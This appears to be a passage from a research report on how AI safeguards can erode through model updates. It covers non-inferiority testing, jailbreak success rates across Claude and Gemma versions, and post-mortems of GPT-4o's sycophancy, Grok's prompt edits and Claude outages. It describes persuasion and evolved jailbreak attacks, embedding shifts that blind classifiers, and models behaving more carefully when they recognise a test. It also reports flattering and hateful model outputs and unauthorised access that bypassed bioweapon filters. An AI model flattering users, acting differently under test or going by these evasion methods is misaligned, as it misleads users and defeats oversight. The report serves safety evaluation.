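Both controls slow good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under BAC and 77.1% under Reset. The controls also depend on stable conditions. When Feng and colleagues made bad versions look better at certain times, the software ended at about 63% on both measures under BAC, compared with 77% for software that had never changed. They concluded that BAC and BABR could not limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggested, as one option, a full expert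 review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a newer method for changing conditions. The method learns from incoming data how readily to approve updates, and the software can decline to make a prediction for a fixed penalty. The average loss stays below that penalty plus a small margin, as long as conditions change only gradually. An AI product could similarly refuse a request or pass it to a person. But its users include attackers, and a new attack can spread within days, so the assumption of gradual change is much less safe.

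### Passing because the test is too weak

In the filter example, the developer knew exactly how effective each version was. A real test only estimates this from a sample, and a small sample can make a bad update easier to approve. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare a rule that releases an update unless the test proves an unacceptable loss with a stricter rule that releases it only if the test rules out such a loss. Only the stricter rule is a true non-inferiority test.

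In one of their simulations, an update lost slightly more than the permitted 2 points in one of 32 categories and improved in all the others. With 512 test examples per category, the lenient rule released the update in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%. A safeguard could fail in the same way if it became weaker only against, for example, requests about cyberattacks. Gains elsewhere would hide the loss in an overall average. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) likewise found that tests aimed at specific risk areas revealed declines between model versions that overall scores did not show.

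When Zhang and colleagues tried the strict rule on small image-recognition models, it blocked every update, including a set that had raised average accuracy, because each category had only 35 to 37 test examples. A team whose update is blocked may be tempted to adjust it and retest it on the same data. In a simulation with 100 slightly harmful candidate updates, at least one passed 97.5% of the time.

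Even the strict rule covers only one update. Zhang and colleagues note that the permitted losses accumulate over repeated releases. They suggest using a fixed reference version or limiting total losses, but did not test either.

### How many prompts does a test need?

A frozen baseline also makes small declines much cheaper to detect. Suppose 1% of dangerous requests get past a safeguard, and each update raises that failure rate by a tenth, first to 1.1%, then to 1.21%, and after ten updates to 2.6%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A standard formula gives the number of test prompts, n, that it needs for each version:

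n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. For a single update, p₁ is 0.010 and p₂ is 0.011, so n is about 7.85 × 0.0208 ÷ 0.000001, or 163,000.

| Updates since the baseline | Failure rate | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 163,000 |
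| 2 | 1.21% | 39,000 |
| 3 | 1.33% | 16,500 |
| 5 | 1.61% | 5,400 |
| 10 | 2.59% | 1,100 |

The number of prompts needed falls so quickly because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A developer that used 1,100 prompts and compared each version only with the previous one would get a significant result about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. If it compared each version with a frozen baseline instead, the same 1,100 prompts would give it an 80% chance of noticing the decline by the tenth update.

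The developer can use fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones, since some prompts are hard for any version. In the best case, where an update adds new failures and fixes none, about 8,000 prompts would be enough to detect a single step. Real updates usually fix some failures and cause others, and models do not always give the same answer twice, so the number needed is between 8,000 and 163,000.

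A test of about a thousand prompts is small enough to run after changes that never reach formal review. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever the model or its prompt templates change.

### How safety behaviour has changed across model versions

Several studies from 2026 measured successive versions of the same models. They found declines, improvements and stability.

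Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two kinds of automated attack on each. A persuasion attack rewords a request once to make it sound legitimate, while a search attack keeps rewriting it in response to the model's answers. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

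| Successful attacks | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, all attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

The newest model was the weakest overall, mainly because persuasion worked much better on it. It did improve in child safety, one of the most serious areas, where the success rate of search attacks fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1.

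Part of Fable 5's lead came from answering less often. It answered only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. When it did answer, search attacks worked on it almost as often as on Opus 4.8. An empty answer still protects the public, but that protection may disappear when a developer responds to complaints about too many refusals.

Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which weakens the comparison. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but not its exact size.

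Google's open Gemma models also became more vulnerable to attack in one generation, then less vulnerable in the next. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested each model with a program that evolves new attacks and keeps the most effective ones. The attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Mitra ran the program three times per model, and every Gemma 3 result was worse than every result for Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. But three runs are too few for statistical significance, and the models also differ in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters.

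Someone who compared only Gemma 1 with Gemma 4 would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the security of code written by three families of Chinese models. The gap between code that works and code that is also secure widened in the middle versions, then narrowed again by the newest. A frozen baseline therefore helps only if the developer uses it on every version.

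Other results are more encouraging. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published attack methods against four Llama and eight GPT models, and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often against newer models. Developers can train against published attacks, so this result may overstate how well the newer models resist unfamiliar ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much more resistant, although some attacks spread over several messages still worked more than half the time.

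*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found little change in how models respond to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of text about hate speech. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests the models complied with stayed below 0.12%, and the share of harmless requests they refused rose from 6.62% to 8.61%.

None of these studies found the slow, steady decline seen in the bio-creep simulations. Safety behaviour either stayed about the same or changed abruptly, sometimes improving and sometimes worsening. But the studies compare separate releases, which normally go through a formal review. Bio-creep is most plausible in the small changes between releases, and nobody outside the companies has published a comparable series of measurements of those changes.

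### What a frozen baseline can miss

A fixed set of attacks can become outdated within a single model generation. Mitra replayed the attacks evolved for each Gemma model on the others. Attacks from other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A team that had saved its Gemma 2 attacks would have seen their success rate fall from 19.0% to below 7% and concluded that Gemma 3 was safer. Fresh attacks, however, succeeded against Gemma 3 33.7% of the time.

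The saved attacks were misleading because the program had selected them for working on the older model. Mitra also tried 400 plain harmful requests that had not gone through this selection, and their success rate rose from 5.2% on Gemma 2 to 11.3% on Gemma 3. A developer could therefore freeze both a set of plain requests and its procedure for finding new attacks, including the computing time it spends searching.

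Attackers also get better tools, which raises the level of protection the public needs, so a safeguard can match its baseline and still lose safety margin. If a developer switches to a stronger attacker in its tests, it can't tell how much of a change in the results comes from the safeguard, as happened in Franco's study. Running the new attacker on the old version too solves this, but only if the developer has kept a working copy of that version with its classifiers and system prompt. Outsiders often lose access to old versions. During the research for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the provider restricted access to one of the models under study, Claude Sonnet 4.

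The same study shows why the grader has to stay fixed. It used AI models to score essays, and in four of five cases, upgrading the scoring model clearly changed how closely its scores agreed with the reference scores, with agreement rising in two cases and falling in two. The date in the system prompt can also affect results. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that the success rate of one type of attack ranged from 58% to 93% depending on which plausible date the prompt contained. A developer that repeats a test a year later with the current date may mistake this effect for a change in the safeguard.

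A model may also recognise a test that has been used for a long time. The test's prompts may have leaked into the training data, or they may look unlike real requests. If the model then behaves more carefully than it does with ordinary users, the test will show a stable safeguard even if it has weakened in ordinary use. A developer can keep part of the test secret and mix in prompts that resemble current traffic, but it then has to check that the new prompts are about as hard as the old ones.

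In medicine, a trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish a treatment that works from one that does not. *Through the looking glass* explains that a non-inferiority trial without assay sensitivity may still produce a positive result, because both treatments look the same. Anything that makes the treatments look more alike has this effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An AI developer could also wrongly pass an inferior version if its product sent some test prompts for both versions to the same backup model.

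European regulators suggest adding a placebo group to drug trials where possible. The equivalent for AI would be to also run the test on a deliberately weakened system, such as one with the classifier switched off. If the weakened system passes too, the test can't detect that weakening.

Finally, a developer that tests each safeguard separately can miss a joint decline, such as the correlated drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe. This can happen when a classifier reads the model's embeddings, the internal numbers that represent a text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* shifted the embeddings slightly, by about one degree of angle. The classifier's score for separating safe from unsafe text fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. It remained confident in most of its wrong answers, so ordinary monitoring would not have revealed the problem. The shift was artificial, but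 retraining a model also changes its embeddings, so one update could weaken both the model's own refusals and the classifier meant to back them up.

Small losses in two safeguards also compound. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and a classifier catches 95% of the rest, so that 0.25% get through. If an update lowers both figures to 93.5%, each safeguard still passes a test that allows a 2-point drop from its own frozen baseline, but 0.42% of dangerous requests now get through, an increase of more than two-thirds. To detect that increase, the developer would have to test the two safeguards together on about 18,000 prompts per version.

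## When have changes to deployed AI systems escaped review, and who noticed?

AI companies sometimes publish a post-mortem after a change to a live product goes wrong, explaining what they changed, why their checks missed the problem and what they will do differently. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all did this in 2025, and Anthropic did so again in April 2026. These accounts are the most direct public evidence of how faulty changes reach users, although each company wrote its own and outsiders can check only parts of them. Most of the episodes concern how a model talks to users or the quality of its work, not a safeguard against severe harm, but they show how well a company's checks perform on changes that its staff considered routine.

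### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that made its answers worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier.

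The fault came from the final stage of training, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

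OpenAI did review the update. It ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and a set of safety tests that could block a release. Expert staff also spent time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. But the safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

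The A/B test was badly suited to catching flattery because it relied on ratings, stated preferences and usage, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on user ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and testing.

Only expert testers sensed a problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good metrics rather than this vague impression, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

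*The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) recounts that many users posted screenshots of the model's fawning replies. OpenAI was also watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the first release.

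OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It now promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial with volunteers. Most importantly, it promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.

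OpenAI may have acted on a similar principle in September 2026, when, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Unauthorised behaviour is a much more obvious safety problem than flattery, so the case doesn't show whether a tester's unease about tone would now stop a launch.

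### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Three changes to its instructions caused controversies in 2025.

In February 2025, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" appeared in Grok's system prompt. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), several X users found the line because xAI let users see the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the edit without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed the line after people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should".

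Outsiders found the fault quickly and, unusually, could also see its cause. A user who had only Grok's answers might have noticed that it avoided certain sources, but could not have told whether the prompt, the training or the search tool was responsible. But the system had no effective check before the edit went live, so it depended on outsiders reading the prompt.

In the next incident, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* called the change in Grok's opinions impossible to ignore. xAI already had a review process for prompt edits, but whoever made this one bypassed it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide'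 due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Neowin (2025) noted that the company did not disclose who was responsible.

In response, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and, in a passage quoted by IT-Online, invited the public to comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. Around the same time, Grok gave replies questioning the Holocaust death toll. When The Decoder (2025) reported on those replies, xAI had not said whether the 14 May edit had caused them.

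These measures did not prevent a worse incident in July. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok bot on X, and the update unexpectedly restored old instructions that the company had stopped using. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

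In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it first noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. It therefore took several hours to switch the bot off after noticing the replies, even though it had promised constant monitoring two months earlier. To find the cause, its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed. They blamed three passages. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok tended to add more hate speech to threads that already contained it. Afterwards, xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

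In mid-July, Willison searched the history of xAI's already published prompts for the line about political correctness and reported that it was not there. This fits xAI's explanation, since instructions added through other code would not appear in the published file. It also means that a careful reader of that file could not have found the fault. Willison noted that xAI updated the file by hand and urged the company to publish each new prompt there automatically.

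In a post that Maginative (2025) reproduced, Musk instead blamed "garbage" in the underlying model and said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt. Both accounts could be partly right, because an instruction to match a thread's tone may do more harm in a model trained on worse material. People outside xAI could test this only by running the old instructions on the same model.

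### Weeks of degraded answers from Claude

In August and September 2025, three separate faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The faults did not involve prompts or training.

The most widespread fault began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts, and some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which inadvertently sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

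The effect was uneven, which these averages don't show. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages were then likely to go there too, so some customers had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. On Amazon's cloud service, the misrouted share never went above 0.18%.

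A second fault, which Anthropic introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code.

The third fault had a longer history. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next pieces of text. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely piece, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users. Carlucci and colleagues give the example of staff deleting a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. That carries a similar risk, because the staff may not know everything the rule does.

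All these changes were subject to Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and an initial trial on a small group. The checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing error was also hard to detect at first because it affected so few requests. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and misrouting a question halves that chance. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score falls by about a third of a percentage point, and by the standard sample-size formula a developer would need roughly 250,000 questions per version to detect the drop reliably. With 16% misrouted, about 700 would be enough, but only if the test questions went through the same servers as customers' requests.

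Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the normal level of complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. Its privacy rules slowed the work because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. The company deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished rolling it out to its own platform on 16 September. On 12 September, it was still adding a model to the list of those affected in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

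Anthropic then developed more sensitive tests, began checking for unexpected characters before each deployment, and promised to test the live systems continuously. It also denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand. The post-mortem covers answer quality and contains no figures on whether misrouted requests were refused more or less often.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The best-documented case from 2026 is closer to one in which several reasonable decisions added up. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

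| Change | Reason | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Some users faced long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster and cheaper to resume | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had acted |
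| Told the model to keep its messages very short | A new model was wordy | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic made the first change knowingly, after its tests showed slightly less intelligent results but much shorter waits. It explained the decision in a message in the product. Users could switch back, but most kept the default.

The second change passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and staff had used the software themselves. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, one of which suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Many employees were also using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. After it began looking, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

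Anthropic tested the new instruction on length internally for several weeks and saw no sign of trouble. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction.

Users again noticed first. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Several users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. The API, which businesses use to connect their own software to the models, was unaffected, so an outside researcher testing the same models through it would have found no decline.

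Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, has made those changes easier to audit, and wants more of its staff to use the public version. If a change might make the model less intelligent, Anthropic will also release it gradually and watch it for longer. The post-mortem has no such rule for changes that might weaken a safeguard.

### Single mistakes and real accumulation

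| Episode | Checks before release | Time in effect | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Passed tests, though some testers were uneasy | About 5 days | Users, and OpenAI's monitoring |
| Grok, February 2025 | Employee asked nobody | Brief | Users who read the prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone bypassed the review | Several hours | People reading Grok's replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unknown | 16 hours | xAI noticed the next morning, when the replies were already public |
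| Claude routing error, 2025 | Ordinary engineering checks | 30 days to the first fix | Users |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Reviews and tests | 4 to 34 days for each change | Users |

Someone clearly skipped the required approval in only two of these episodes, xAI's in February and May. OpenAI and Anthropic followed their procedures, but those procedures did not measure what went wrong. Stricter rules about who may approve a change would have helped xAI but would have done little about the GPT-4o update.

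Grok's February and May incidents did not involve accumulated changes. In each, one bad edit caused the problem, and removing that edit was enough to fix it. The July incident also followed a single update, but that update did harm only because xAI had left old instructions in its code.

The GPT-4o case shows part of the process, because several adjustments that looked good separately caused trouble together. But OpenAI released them all at once and could remove them by reverting to the previous version. It is unknown whether sycophancy had also been growing more slowly. OpenAI had released a series of updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but no release test tracked sycophancy, so it had no fixed baseline for measuring it.

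Claude Code in 2026 is the closest match. All three changes were meant to save time or computing costs, so the same pressure pushed them in the same direction, as in the correlated drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe. The losses from the first two changes overlapped for only 12 days, and Anthropic had reversed both before it made the third. The changes reduced the quality of the product, which customers pay for and complain about.

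The episodes show that several of the conditions for a safeguard to weaken through a long series of small losses exist inside AI companies. Changes that look harmless alone can cause problems in combination, tests can miss a real decline for weeks, and staff can remove a protection without knowing everything it does. However, none of the episodes shows such a series of losses.

### Why the known failures are mostly visible ones

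Flattery, hate speech, stray Thai characters and forgetfulness in coding agents are all visible in a model's answers. Millions of people read those answers and could compare them with the previous week's. A company has little choice but to explain such failures. Public cases are therefore a biased sample that overrepresents failures users can see.

The bias can be strong. Suppose companies have 100 visible failures and 100 hidden ones, and the public learns of 90 of the visible ones but only 5 of the hidden ones. About 95% of the known cases would then be visible failures, even though only half of all failures were visible.

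Weakened safeguards are especially likely to stay hidden. Ordinary users rarely ask for help with weapons, so most would never notice that a classifier had stopped blocking such requests. If the looser classifier also raises fewer false alarms, customers will be pleased. Someone who gets a dangerous answer may have good reason not to report it. Gradual changes are also harder to notice. Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery partly because it appeared within days, and a decline spread over a year would give them no sharp contrast.

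One large failure of a hidden safeguard became public because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a gap in the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

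The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even less capable attackers. Anthropic thinks one of them could probably have hired a malicious person before April 2026. The exception existed from the start and was not a later loosening, but like erosion it was hard to detect, because the safeguard still worked for the public and nothing looked wrong from outside.

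Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people typed on the platforms during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring, though it depends on how much the search missed.

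The gap also distorted Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026. The report rated the risk as very low while the classifiers were still off for contractors, because the company had not considered those platforms. Anthropic has since revised the rating to low and said that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic learned of a related failure only through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Separately, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions new controls to prevent employees from accidentally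 running agents with weaker protections.

Known cases also depend on which companies choose to disclose. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing much that it did not have to, but says it may have left out the worst. The hidden restriction in Fable 5 also appeared in Anthropic's own system card. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic appears so often in the public record partly because it publishes more. A developer with no known failures of this kind may have better controls or may not have looked for them.

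## Which changes must a developer review or report, under its own rules and under the law?

AI developers set out in their safety frameworks when a changed model needs another safety assessment. California and the European Union have added legal duties since 2025, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these rules apply when a model becomes more capable. Far fewer apply when a developer loosens a safeguard on an existing model, and only some of them cover the combined effect of small changes.

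### How the early frameworks counted small changes

The first frameworks limited how far a model could develop before its next round of tests. Anthropic's, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The three-month limit was meant to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, further training of an existing model. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning.

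These limits applied to cumulative change. If each update raised a model's effective compute by 20%, no single update would look important, but eight would compound to a 4.3-fold increase, so the eighth would trigger Anthropic's tests.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) discloses on its policy updates page that its last tests under the old rule finished three days late. The later policy, as quoted by METR, counted the interval from the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. It measured fine-tuning in calendar time because Anthropic had no way to measure its effect directly.

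Each comprehensive assessment compared the model with a fixed capability threshold, so a long series of small gains would still bring it closer to failing. Restarting the count after each assessment therefore did not cause the problem seen in chains of non-inferiority tests.

All three companies have since dropped these numbers. OpenAI replaced its doubling rule in April 2025, Google DeepMind had replaced its own by September 2025, and Anthropic removed its rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to METR's December 2025 survey, the South Korean company Naver still had such a rule. It aimed to assess its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold.

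### The current rules at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, bases reporting mainly on a schedule. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

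Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, staff check a model after each round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. They look for meaningful new abilities or materially better performance since the last version that had a full assessment, so small gains over several rounds are counted together. A material gain requires another full assessment only if Google also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The September 2025 version of the framework did not have this second condition.

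*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, praises the new process as easier to understand, but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement and does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

OpenAI's rule covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that its existing safeguards report does not address. Examples include incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* cites more frequent deployments as a reason for evaluations that can run at scale.

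| Developer | What triggers a new assessment | Do small gains in capability add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months pass, or a model is significantly more capable | Yes, at the next Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind | A material gain that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | Yes, if Google judges the total to be material |
| OpenAI | An update could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | No running total, but the thresholds stay fixed |

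OpenAI is revising its rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model might have reached the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks while still in development. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 7 August and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, where it had previously required monitoring only for training and evaluations. It also promised to extend the framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment.

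Words such as "material" and "significant" let the company decide whether a change needs a long assessment, and it may lose money if it decides that one does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account appears in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Numerical limits reduce this pressure because they leave less to interpret, but Anthropic's experience with the three-month rule suggests that they can also lead to hurried tests.

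These triggers mostly concern what a model can do. If a developer sets a classifier to block fewer requests, the model's abilities stay the same, so Google's test for a new capability assessment would not apply. OpenAI's rule might apply if the change were large enough to make the safeguards report no longer applicable. Anthropic must keep to the safeguards it described in its last Risk Report or report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in its next Risk Report. A reader might therefore wait six months to learn about a loosened safeguard, and Anthropic decides what is noteworthy.

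For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's policy also has something close to a frozen baseline, because the company plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it introduced in 2025. This would prevent small losses in robustness from adding up, provided that Anthropic still has working copies of the original classifiers and compares new ones with them using current attacks. The policy does not require that comparison.

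### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models use much more computing power on each answer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, almost 40 points more than the 45.1% an earlier Deep Think had reached. Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary thinking mode had scored 31.1%.

In its framework at the time, Google promised to assess risk again when a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google published no safety results with the release of Deep Think, so the Midas Project asked the company whether it had run a new evaluation. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had run extra safety evaluations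 and that the results supported the launch.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a model card, seven days after the Deep Think update. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, concluded that the new Deep Think had been running this newer model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page supports that, since it lists the 84.6% result under that name with the date February 2026. For that week, people seem to have been using a model that Google had not announced.

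The scores also suggest that most of the improvement came from the new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the same puzzles without Deep Think, 46 points above its predecessor. Deep Think added another 7.5 points.

Google has a reasonable defence on several points. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the new model as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson's first answer may have been imprecise rather than false. The framework required an assessment but did not require Google to publish it on launch day. Puzzle scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

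The card's results were also fairly reassuring. Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, focused on Deep Think, and found that the model reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. It had crossed the earlier warning level for cyberattacks, as previous Gemini models had, but in that area Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for computing costs. On a set of AI research tasks where a score of 1 matches a human baseline, the average rose from 1.04 to 1.27, still below the warning level.

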